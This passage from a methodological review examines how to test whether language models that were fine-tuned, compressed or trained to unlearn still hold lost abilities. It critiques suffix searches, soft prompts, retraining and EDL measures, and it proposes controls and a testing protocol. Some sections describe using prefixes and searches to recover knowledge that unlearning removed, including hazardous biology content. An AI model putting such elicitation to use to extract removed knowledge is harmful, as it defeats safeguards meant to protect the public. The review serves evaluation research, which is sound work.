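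The calculation shows only that the string was long enough to hold the answers. It is not obvious how a search that used fewer than ten questions could have put the answers to over a thousand others into it. The calculation is a more serious objection to Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the search used the answer to every item, or part of a rationale for it. A 20-token suffix could hold about 300 bits, and fewer than two bits are needed to convey the choice of answer.

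Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the biology test itself until it overfitted, then fitted a prefix to that model using seven of the questions. When they gave this prefix to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but it might instead have helped the original model use what it already knew about biology. A prefix fitted to the original model would have been a useful comparison.

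Their results show that searched prompts can work for one form of answer and not another. In the unlearned model, the 100-token string gave 53.9% when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when the model wrote the answer out. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers add as little new information to the model as possible and report how much they add.

### The missing control

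Sun and colleagues didn't run their suffix search on a model that had never learned the task. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a related test, in which experimenters retrain an unlearned model on some of the lost facts and test it on others. The paper's general rule is that the same retraining should not raise the score of a model that never learned any of those facts.

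They already had suitable models, because they tested every model on each task just before training on it to measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones. In one of their two training orders, for example, QQP comes fifth, so the model saved after the fourth task had not trained on QQP. They could have taken 100 questions that this model got wrong and searched for suffixes in the same way. If the search also recovered more than 90% of them, the original result would no longer be evidence of a retained ability. If it recovered far fewer, the case for pseudo forgetting would be much stronger.

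Pretraining complicates this comparison, because a model may be able to do a task before any fine-tuning on it. Mistral-7B averaged roughly 50% on tasks just before training on them, close to its 51.48% average across all tasks after the whole sequence. A high recovery rate on the earlier version could therefore come from a skill learned in pretraining.

Aiming the search at wrong answers as well avoids this difficulty and needs only the forgetting model. For the pair of sentences about Maria, the tester would search for one suffix that produces "entailment" and another that produces "contradiction". If both searches succeed equally often, the recovery rate reflects the power of the search. The model may still have the skill, though, because a model that can compare sentences may be just as easy to force into a mistake. If the correct label is much easier to reach, that is evidence that the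 model still favors it.

How easily a search succeeds does seem to vary with what the model has learned. Cherepanova and Zou tried to make a Llama-2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books produce 60 sentences of Harry Potter facts. They succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model. A recovery rate is therefore more informative when reported with a comparison rate.

The rationales the models wrote with a suffix are another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, to compare them with the rationales from before the forgetting.

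| Rationale compared with the old one | MNLI | BoolQA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting model, no help | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.254 |
| Forgetting model, with a suffix | 0.287 | 0.313 | 0.286 |
| Written by Llama3.1-70B | 0.410 | 0.472 | 0.404 |
| Model that kept practicing old tasks | 0.439 | 0.493 | 0.436 |

The rationales produced with a suffix were barely closer to the old ones than the failed rationales were. Different wording doesn't explain this well, because rationales from Llama3.1-70B, a different model, overlapped considerably more with the old ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model with a suffix still tended to produce words related to the newest task. In many cases, the suffix seems to have brought back the right label without the old reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it reactivated an intact ability.

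### A score for how hard the ability is to activate

Sun and colleagues also found that the forgetting models relied less on the instruction while writing a rationale, so they devised a score for how well an instruction still activates the right ability. The score uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. For an instruction I and a correct rationale R, rationale-guidance difficulty is:

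RGD = (new model's perplexity for R after I) / (old model's perplexity for R without I)

A higher score is supposed to mean that the instruction has more trouble activating the ability. The derivation treats a model as having separate abilities c₁, c₂ and so on. The instruction activates an ability, and the ability produces the rationale:

P(R | I) = Σ P(R | cₙ) × P(cₙ | I)

Sun and colleagues then assume that each ability responds only to its own task's instruction and that abilities for different kinds of task are independent. From this they conclude that the probability of activating the right ability c* is:

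P(c* | I) = P(R | I) / P(R)

The assumption doesn't fit the paper's tasks. Three of the 15 are about entailment and several others are about the sentiment of reviews, so the abilities must overlap. The assumption also rules out the failure the paper tries to explain, in which an entailment instruction activates topic sorting. And the ratio can't generally be a probability, because it will usually be much greater than 1. For example, a rationale about Maria is far more likely after a prompt about Maria than without one.

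The more serious problem is that the derivation uses a single model, while the score divides a figure for the new model by a figure for the old one. That comparison is valid only if the new model can still produce the rationale as well as the old one could, which is what the experiments were supposed to establish. The invented perplexities below show the consequence.

| | Old model | New model, instruction no longer works | New model, ability damaged |
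|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity without the instruction | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Perplexity with the instruction | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| RGD | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the rationale is no harder for the model than before, but the instruction has stopped helping. In the last column, the instruction still halves the perplexity, but the model has become worse at this kind of reasoning. The score is the same in both cases because it leaves out the new model's perplexity without the instruction. Testers can tell the two cases apart with almost no extra work by measuring both models with and without the instruction.

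The score may still be useful for deciding which old tasks a model should practice during later training. Sun and colleagues gave more practice examples to tasks with higher scores, and final average accuracy was 0.9 to 2.8 points higher than when every task got the same number. Gains this small could come from variation between training runs. Even if they are real, they would show only that the score identifies tasks the model has got worse at, since extra practice helps with both kinds of damage.

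## Training a prompt or a few weights: recovery or new learning

A tester can also try to restore lost performance by training a soft prompt or some of the model's weights. This often works, but training can also teach the model a skill it no longer has. If a tester retrains the model that answered "Health and Wellness" on a thousand new entailment pairs, it will probably judge Maria's sentences correctly afterward. Its score would be the same whether it had recovered the old skill or learned it again from scratch.

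A test that involves training therefore needs a way to tell recovery from new learning. The earliest work on language models tried to infer which had occurred from the kind of training that succeeded. Better designs use training data that can't contain the missing answers, or measure how much information the training supplied.

### Repairing compressed models

In *(Dynamic) Prompting Might Be All You Need to Repair Compressed LLMs* (2023), an early version of their work on displaced knowledge, Hoang and colleagues compressed Llama-7b and OPT-6.7b by either storing each weight in 3 bits or deleting half of the weights. They then tried to repair the damage. They hypothesized that compression either destroys knowledge, in which case retraining with LoRA would be the suitable repair, or only displaces it, in which case a prompt would be.

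They trained both kinds of repair on about 41 million tokens of general text. LoRA added at most 9.4 million trained parameters, and a soft prompt at most 0.4 million. They also tried prefix tuning, which places trained vectors at every layer of the model, not only at the input.

Their own method used two soft prompts of different lengths and chose between them for each question. It measured how much attention the question's tokens gave each prompt, kept the one that received more, and hid the other. The table shows the average scores of Llama-7b on nine tests, with the best result for each kind of repair.

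| Repair | 3-bit weights | Half the weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.55 | 57.23 |
| LoRA | 58.06 | 57.63 |
| One soft prompt | 58.42 | 57.50 |
| Chosen soft prompts | 58.79 | 57.53 |
| Prefix tuning | 55.85 | 53.05 |

The chosen prompts added 1.24 points to the 3-bit model's score. Neither the text nor the tables give the uncompressed model's average, so we can't calculate what share of the loss from compression this represents. It would be about half of a 2.5-point loss but only about an eighth of a 10-point loss.

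### Whether the repair reveals the damage

Hoang and colleagues concluded that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than erasing it. But the success of a prompt supports this only if training a prompt can't add new knowledge, which is doubtful. The weights added by LoRA can probably also elicit knowledge the model still has, so a success with LoRA wouldn't necessarily point to relearning.

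A soft prompt trained on 41 million tokens could learn a lot. At 16 bits each, its 0.4 million numbers can hold 6.4 million bits, thousands of times more than the searched text suffixes in the previous section. The paper's null hypothesis allows for this, since it includes the possibility that prompting might recover the knowledge "from scratch". In the paper's favor, the training text was general and probably contained few of the answers to the test questions. The 3-bit model's score on TriviaQA rose from 33.02 to 36.39 with the chosen prompts, and the prompts seem unlikely to have learned that much trivia. They may instead have adapted the damaged model to ordinary text, which would help on many tests without fitting either hypothesis well.

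Training weights can elicit an ability the model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, which is very little room for a new skill. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still far fewer than the millions trained in Hoang and colleagues' LoRA repairs.

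The two kinds of repair also score too close together to support a diagnosis. The chosen prompts beat LoRA by 0.73 points on the 3-bit Llama model, but LoRA was 0.10 points ahead when half the weights were removed. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs. Prefix tuning made the model worse in both cases, although a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt by using the vectors that prompt would produce at each layer. Its failure must therefore come from how it was trained, and isn't evidence of what compression did to the knowledge.

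Hoang and colleagues also found that the compressed model's attention patterns differed more from the uncompressed model's with a soft prompt than with LoRA, which they took as a sign of redirection. But any prompt draws some attention away from the rest of the text, whether or not it contains new information. Training the same kind of prompt on the uncompressed model would have been a more useful comparison. If that model's score had also risen by 1.24 points, the prompts would have been improving performance generally, not repairing damage from compression.

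### What a prefix can and cannot teach

If we could prove that a trained prompt never teaches a model anything new, a successful prompt would be enough to show that the ability had survived. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, come close to such a proof for a single attention layer. For each token i, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the text, giving token j a share Aᵢⱼ. Its output is an average of information from those tokens, weighted by their shares. Suppose we add a prefix of one trained vector, which attracts a share αᵢ of the attention. Then:

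new share of token j = (1 − αᵢ) × Aᵢⱼ

new output = (1 − αᵢ) × old output + αᵢ × v

Here v is a vector that depends only on the prefix and the model's weights. The prefix shrinks all the old shares by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. If a head attends from "tomato" mainly to "salad", it will still give "salad" more weight than the other words of the text. The prefix can only weaken the old output and push it in a fixed direction.

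Petrov and colleagues trained a small model to sort digits in ascending order and then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning succeeded, but with a trained prefix the model still attended to the zeros first. For one list of ten digits, its answer began 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3. They conclude that prefixes can elicit and combine skills from pretraining, but may not be able to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

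The word "may" is important here. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, also titled *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, called these methods "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the later version changed "strictly" to "potentially". The equations hold for a layer whose other inputs stay the same, as they do in the first layer. In deeper layers, the prefix has already changed those inputs, so the attention between words can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes altered attention patterns considerably, and that longer prefixes altered them more. This is consistent with the equations, because a prefix always receives some attention, but it makes them a weak guarantee for a model with many layers.

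Petrov and colleagues also prove that a soft prompt can supply a model's answers if the model's weights are designed for it. In their small transformer, one trained vector acts as a lookup table that determines the reply to every possible input token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⱽ possible sets of replies. The vector can select any of them, whereas an ordinary token could select at most V. Pretrained models' weights aren't designed this way, but the proof refutes any general claim that soft prompts can't supply answers.

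Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, reach a similar pair of results. There is a transformer powerful enough to approximate any reasonably smooth function when given the right prompt. But no prompt, however long, can make a given single layer reproduce certain small sets of examples.

An experiment with coin flips makes the limits easier to see. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random. Such a network starts out undecided and estimates the bias from the flips it sees. After h heads in n flips, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is:

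(h + 1) / (n + 2)

To prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a tester can put invented flips before the real ones. Six flips with one head give an estimate of 2/8, or 25%, and a longer run of flips would bring it closer to 20%. A soft prompt of six vectors did better than every possible sequence of six flips and made the predictions optimal. So when a soft prompt works, there may be no prompt of the same length in ordinary words that would also work.

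The experimenters then changed the target to a coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Training the weights could prepare the network properly for this, but no prompt could. A long run of flips makes the network's predictions settle on one bias, while a balanced run makes it predict heads with a probability near 50%, which is wrong for both coins. In this setting, a prompt could select one of the tasks the network had learned but couldn't produce a new combination of them.

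The same study also gives good evidence that a successful soft prompt doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge. With a soft prompt, even networks with random, untrained weights could predict coin flips well, so the prompt must have supplied whatever knowledge of the coin they used. The task is very easy, since the best prediction for a single known coin is the same number every time, so we shouldn't expect a soft prompt to teach an untrained network trivia.

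*Probing via Prompting* (2022) measured this effect for language tasks by training prefixes for a GPT-2 model with random weights. The prefixes scored far above chance but barely above always giving the most common label, which suggests that they had learned little beyond that label. When a forgetting test has unequal numbers of each label, the score to beat is therefore the share of examples with the most common label. However, random weights are an extreme comparison because they contain no language ability for the prefixes to build on.

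### Retraining on facts that can't help each other

Another solution is to retrain as much as necessary, but only on data that doesn't contain the missing answers. Zheng and colleagues did this in their work on spurious forgetting by inventing 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Because they started from a model with random weights, they knew where it had learned each fact.

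They first trained the model on statements about 100,000 of these people, such as "Curtis Chase Emley recognizes his birth anniversary on May 28, 1952". Next, in what they call Task 0, they trained it to answer questions about the same people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" In Task 1, the model learned about another 20,000 people.

Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and later rose only to about 20%. To find out whether the facts were still in the model, Zheng and colleagues retrained each of several saved versions on half of the Task 0 data for a single pass and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for versions saved during the first 150 steps and 96% for the one saved at the end of Task 1.

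The retraining couldn't have taught the model these answers. Curtis's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays or from the name of his university. A model that had lost the facts could only guess. If there were 100 equally common majors, for example, it would name the right one about 1% of the time. The only likely exception is the employer's city. If everyone at a company works in the same city, a model that remembers a person's employer could learn the city from a colleague's entry. This would affect at most one of the six kinds of question.

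This is much stronger evidence than a suffix search that uses the correct answers. The measurements understate the recovery, because the drop to 10% was measured on only the first token of each answer, while the 96% requires the whole answer to match. A fully correct answer must have the right first token, so at most 20% of answers were fully correct before retraining.

The retraining used a lot of data, about 300,000 of the 600,000 facts about the 100,000 people. This doesn't weaken the case against erasure, because the model couldn't learn Curtis's birthday from even a million unrelated facts. But it limits the practical meaning of the result. The experiment shows that the answers were still somewhere in the weights, but not whether a new prompt or a few demonstrations would have brought them out.

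Recovery was almost complete after 150 steps, when most of the drop in accuracy had already happened, and declined slightly while the model learned about the new people. The missing 4% may be old facts that eroded in that period, or facts that needed more retraining. A small model trained only on invented biographies may also forget differently from a large one with varied, overlapping knowledge. The result shows that accuracy can collapse while nearly all the facts remain, but not how often this happens in models that people use.

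### Why the same split proves less for skills

Splitting the data works for biographies because each fact has to be learned separately, but a skill carries over to new cases. If a tester retrains a model on half of a set of entailment questions, the model should do well on the other half even if it had completely lost the skill, because the training half teaches it how to compare sentences.

This affects Zheng and colleagues' evidence from TRACE, a benchmark in which a model learns eight tasks in turn, including specialized question answering, code completion and mathematical reasoning. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the sequence and found that accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on later tasks, without further training on the earlier task's data.

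A rebound from zero makes complete erasure unlikely, since training on a different task would rarely rebuild a lost skill. But the later tasks could have taught part of it, or restored an answer format that the scoring program accepts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge TRACE's tasks require may overlap between tasks and with pretraining, which is why they invented the biographies. The TRACE results suggest that the pattern seen with the biographies also occurs in realistic training, but they are less clear evidence of it.

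For skills, a tester has to measure how much training recovery takes. If the model originally needed a thousand examples to learn entailment and now needs only ten, it has probably kept most of the skill. Hetherington and Seidenberg used this measure, called savings, in their studies of small networks. But counting examples is crude, because one example can be far more informative than another.

### Counting the information in bits

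Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Both have a list of n training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits Alice has to send. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in the same way, and the model's predictions improve.

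The excess description length, or EDL, is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus what n new answers would cost with the fully trained model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and L is the trained model's average loss on test questions. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training, so EDL estimates how much information the model has absorbed that helps it answer new questions.

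In an example with invented numbers, a model starts out guessing on an entailment task with three labels. It needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for each answer, and 0.2 bits after training. If it makes the whole improvement after 10 examples, those examples each need 1.38 bits more than they would after training, and EDL is about 14 bits. If it keeps guessing for 1,000 examples before it improves, EDL is about 1,400 bits. Accuracy before and after training is the same in both cases, but the second model had to take in a hundred times as much information.

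Random labels are a useful check on EDL. A model can memorize them with enough training, but this doesn't help it predict new random labels. The number of bits needed to encode each answer stays at the level of guessing for both old and new questions, so EDL should be about zero however long the model trains.

Donoway and colleagues use another simple case to explain why elicitation can need so little information. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4" and "A simple addition problem". A model that can already do arithmetic may need only one example to learn which kind of reply the tester wants. This explanation fits the invented entailment model, which may already be able to compare sentences and only need to learn that this is the task.

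But they overstate how much one example can do when they write that a label with little uncertainty of its own can still provide many bits about the underlying rule. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit of information. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" would provide 10 bits, but we would expect it only once in 1,024 times. One example can be enough if the model has few abilities to choose from, or if the answer is a longer text with more information than a label.

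Their experiments offer better support. In one, they taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100. This result is particularly relevant to forgetting because the experimenters knew the models already had the skill. In *Bits That Count* (2026), a study of several families of models, elicitation likewise took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level.

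The change in EDL per training example as the data set grows can also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, it should fall steadily because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. In teaching, it may rise at first because the model can't generalize until it has seen enough of the parts of the task. Learning a new answer format can hide this pattern by producing easy improvement early on. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, not a standard phrase such as "The answer is".

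A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. The task may be easy to learn, since a model can learn a rule such as "always answer B" from almost no information. Or the training may have failed, as it must when the labels are random. EDL also depends on the training method, so a value from one study can't serve as a threshold in another.

As with the suffix search, the most informative comparison would be with the model just before it first learned the task. If that version needs 1,400 bits and the forgetting model needs 14, most of the skill has survived. If both need 14, the task was already easy for the model, perhaps because of its pretraining, and we can learn little from the quick recovery about what the later training did.

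### Soft-prompt length as a distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how close a model is to a behavior by the length of the soft prompt it needs. The distance is the smallest number of trained vectors n that brings the model's average prediction error, or loss, down to a chosen threshold T:

distance = smallest n for which loss(n) ≤ T

If no threshold is obvious, a tester can look for the soft prompt length beyond which extra vectors stop helping. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA for this purpose because LoRA changes how the model works internally and may add abilities it didn't have.

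One experiment tests recovery in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning for chat. Nordby trained soft prompts to undo this change and, unlike Hoang and colleagues, also trained soft prompts for the original model. The table shows the losses, where lower is better, and the difference between the two models.

| Soft prompt | Original model | Chat model | Difference |
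|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 vector | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 vectors | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 vectors | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 vectors | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 64 vectors, the chat model has a lower loss than the original model had without a prompt. But the prompt also lowered the original model's loss, probably by adapting it to a different collection of web text from the one it was trained on. When both models have the prompt, the chat model's loss is still 0.0087 higher, about a third of the difference without prompts. Comparing the prompted chat model only with the unprompted original would therefore wrongly suggest that the prompt had restored all the lost performance.

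Even this estimate is uncertain. A single vector made both models worse, raising the original model's loss by 0.0326, so imperfect prompt training can change the loss by more than the whole difference under study. Nordby notes that most of the prompts did not reach their best performance because computing power was limited. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the last third of the gap is real.

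A soft prompt's length is also a rough measure of how much information it holds. Each vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the proofs and coin-flip experiments show that even a short soft prompt can do more than select an existing ability. A one-vector prompt is good evidence that a behavior was already readily available in the model only if the same prompt fails on a model that never learned the task.

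The distances in Nordby's other experiments do look sensible. Four vectors were enough to make three small models repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. Chess needed many more. A 160-million-parameter model's loss on records of chess games fell from 2.40 to 0.91 as the prompt grew to 1,024 vectors, and was still falling slightly at that length.

Yet this model struggled to produce even legal moves. Nordby suggests that the prompt had combined existing mechanisms in the model to imitate surface features, such as chess notation. If chess had been a forgotten task, the loss alone would have looked like an impressive recovery. A tester who trains a soft prompt for an old task should therefore also have the model do the task and score its output.

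## Controls, with a worked example

Nordby gave the original model a soft prompt too, and so could tell that a soft prompt had restored only part of the chat model's lost performance. Prompts in ordinary words need the same comparison, which can change the result a good deal. In the following invented case, a developer fine-tunes a model, its score on an old task falls from 70% to 50%, and a tester then finds a better prompt.

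| | Original prompt | Better prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| New model | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 7 points | |

### How much came back

Measured against the old model's original score, nearly everything came back:

(69 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 95%

Measured against the old model with the same better prompt, the gap shrank from 20 points to 7:

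1 − 7/20 = 65%

Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. A developer who wants to know whether customers will notice a loss can use the 95%, because the new model with the better prompt will get 69% of the answers right, almost as many as customers got before. Someone who wants to know what the fine-tuning did to the model needs the 65%. The better prompt adds 6 points even to the old model, which had forgotten nothing, so a 6-point gain is no sign of recovery. The new model gained 13 points more than that, which is 65% of the original 20-point drop.

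The remaining 7 points, the residual gap, may reflect erased knowledge or a prompt that suits the old model better. Using the 65% figure also means treating a point gained at 50% as equal to a point gained at 70%, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. An old model that started at 98% could gain at most 2 points from any prompt, so almost all of the new model's improvement would count as recovery. If the original gap is only 2 points, a one-point change in the new model's score changes either percentage by 50 percentage points. A report should therefore give all four scores as well as the percentages.

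### The protocol

A full recovery test has seven steps:

1. Write the plan before seeing any test results. It should fix the candidate prompts, the number of attempts at each question, the scoring program, and the largest residual gap that will count as full recovery.
2. Divide the questions into a practice set and a test set. Choose prompts on the practice set only, and try as many for the old model as for the new one.
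3. On the test set, run both models with the original prompt and with every prompt chosen in step 2.
4. Give the same prompts to a model that never learned the task.
5. Disconnect databases, search tools and other models, or run every test with and without them.
6. Ask each question several times. If the budget allows, repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds.
7. Report the residual gap with an interval, along with the never-learned model's scores, the prompts that failed and any departures from the plan.

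The advice to write the plan first comes from fields such as medicine, where researchers register clinical trials in advance. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI tests. Testers can still change their plan, but they must document and justify any change. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds a pilot study and a rule that researchers report negative results. Without that rule, a tester could try forty prompts and mention only the one that worked.

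The practice set prevents a similar problem. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on 200 questions. If the chance errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 57% on average, and the extra 7 points will vanish on new questions. The effect is smaller when all the prompts are tried on the same questions, because they then share some of the luck. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports that prompts chosen by their score on held-out questions did 5 to 7 points better than prompts chosen from a few examples. Some of those prompts were probably better and not just lucky. A tester with several hundred practice questions can look for better prompts without using the test set.

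METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises testers to fix spurious failures even during the final test but to leave real ones alone. An answer cut off by the output limit is a spurious failure, so the tester can raise the limit for both models and rerun the question. If the model wrongly answers "neutral" about Maria, that is a real failure, and the tester may not rewrite the prompt to change the answer.

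### Why failed questions improve on their own

If a tester saves time by retesting only the questions that flipped from right to wrong, some will flip back even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. About 250 of them will be right in the first test and wrong in the second. If the tester asks these 250 again, about 125 will be right, an apparent recovery rate of 50% even though the model lost no performance.

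The tester chose the questions because the model failed them once, but with a success rate of 50% it will fail them only half the time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Most real questions are easier or harder than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, describes well how success rates vary across questions for a model with average accuracy p. We can use the curve to calculate what happens when the model doesn't change between tests:

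share of questions that flip 1→0 = p(1 − p) / 2

share of those that succeed on a retest = (1 + p) / 3

A model with 70% accuracy would appear to forget 10.5% of the questions and then to recover 57% of those.

This applies to models that pick tokens partly at random. If the model always takes the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same wrong answer each time, and the retest will show no recovery. But a trivial change of wording can still turn the answer to a borderline question from wrong to right, so the unchanged retest is weak evidence that a recovery under a new prompt is real.

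Testing all the questions avoids the problem. A tester who can run only the flipped ones should also try several harmless rewordings of the original prompt, and subtract their recovery rate from the better prompt's. If the rewordings recover 57% of the flipped questions and the better prompt recovers 90%, the better prompt's added effect is 33 percentage points. Stricter selection also helps, because a question whose success rate stays at 50% has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being answered correctly five times before fine-tuning and incorrectly five times after it.

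Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all of the 90.0% recovery that Chen and colleagues found on their 300 trivia questions, but it does mean that 90.0% overestimates the effect of the demonstrations.

### Counting the best of several attempts

A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Its chance of being right at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

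So if a tester tries five prompts and counts a question as recovered when any of them works, a model that knows nothing will seem to recover 76% of the questions. With ten prompts, it will seem to recover 94%.

Questions without answer options are less vulnerable, but not immune. A model with a 10% chance of producing the right answer on each attempt has a 41% chance of producing it at least once in five. A success might be worth knowing about, since it shows that the model can produce the answer. But it is evidence of recovery only if the new model does worse with five attempts at the original prompt. The old and never-learned models should also get five attempts. For a claim about ordinary use, the tester should average the attempts or use the single prompt that did best in practice.

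The suffix search that Sun and colleagues used is an extreme case of repeated attempts.

### Answers from outside the weights

A correct answer is evidence about a model's weights only if the answer came from those weights. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied a small model that looks facts up in a database and is meant to store few of them in its weights. They deleted facts from the database and asked about each one twice, once with the lookup on and once with it off. With the lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of the 12,228 pairs.

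With the lookup on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time with the database its developers had released, and 13.6% of the time with databases that contained decoys. For example, after the experimenters deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model took its answer from another entry that gave the city as the seat of government. Someone who tested only the complete system might have thought the capital was still in the weights.

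The 13.6% is an average over three subjects, and it understates how large the problem can be. On countries, the system with decoys gave the deleted answer about 35% of the time. On politicians, it answered almost nothing correctly even before the deletions, so there was little to recover.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that without the lookup the model behaves much like one that never saw the fact, but they didn't test such a model. Their setup may also underestimate what the weights contain, because when the lookup is off, the model gets "unknown" in place of a fact, which could make it less likely to give an answer that its weights do contain.

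Another model can also supply the answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a fine-tuned model answer first, then gave that answer to the original model, which wrote the final response. In one example, a model fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in meals assigned a carbohydrate value to the message "Hello, world!" On average, the three fine-tuned nutrition models recognized non-food requests 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the original models. The combined system recognized them 98.0% of the time.

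Tang and colleagues measure recovery against the old baseline, like the 95% in the invented case. By that measure, the combined system recovered 94.2% of the lost general abilities. This repair is useful and needs no further training, but the model that writes the final answer never lost those abilities, so the result gives no evidence about whether the fine-tuned model still has them.

On a planning test, the original models scored 77.0, the fine-tuned ones 65.9 and the combined system 78.8, a recovery rate of 116%. A rate above 100% means the method did more than undo the loss. The original model may have benefited from the other model's answer, or just from a second look at the problem. A control in which the original model revises its own first answer would help separate these explanations.

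### A model that never learned the task

The prompt can also supply the answer or teach the task, and disconnecting a database won't prevent that. The best check is to give the same prompt to a model that never learned the task. Researchers face much the same problem with probes, small classifiers they train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal states. A probe that labels words correctly may be using information that was already in those states in a usable form, or it may have learned the task during its own training.

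*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. For instance, "table" might always count as an adverb. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows the paper's results for three probes that label parts of speech.

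| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real labels. But the large network can memorize almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. For recovery tests, the results suggest using the weakest help that works, since it is the least able to teach the task.

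The never-learned model should resemble the new model in every other way. A version saved just before the first training on the task is often the best available. For unlearning, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing against a model retrained without the data in question. That is a cleaner control, but retraining a large model takes far more compute than a recovery test. For facts, the tester can also ask all the models for the birthdays of invented people, which none of them could have learned.

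The control can change how we interpret the invented case. Suppose the never-learned model scores either 36% or 66% with the better prompt, while the other two models still score 76% and 69%.

| | Never-learned model scores 36% | Never-learned model scores 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's lead over it | 40 points | 10 points |
| New model's lead over it | 33 points | 3 points |
| Share of the lead that survived | 82.5% | 30% |

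In both columns, the better prompt closes 65% of the original gap and leaves a residual gap of 7 points. In the first column, the new model has kept most of what it gained from learning the task. In the second, a model that never learned the task can score 66%, and the new model has lost most of its advantage over such a model.

Feng and colleagues ran a control of this kind on TOFU, a set of facts about 200 invented authors that researchers use to test unlearning. Phi-1.5, a small language model, came out before TOFU, so it can't have learned those facts. When they fine-tuned the model on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. In a model that had once learned the facts, the same rise would have looked like recovery.

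They blame spurious correlations in the questions. Another possible reason is that the set has ten questions about each author, so unless the experimenters kept each author's questions together, the model could have learned something about an author from one question and used it in another. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment where they retrained a model on some invented people and tested it on others.

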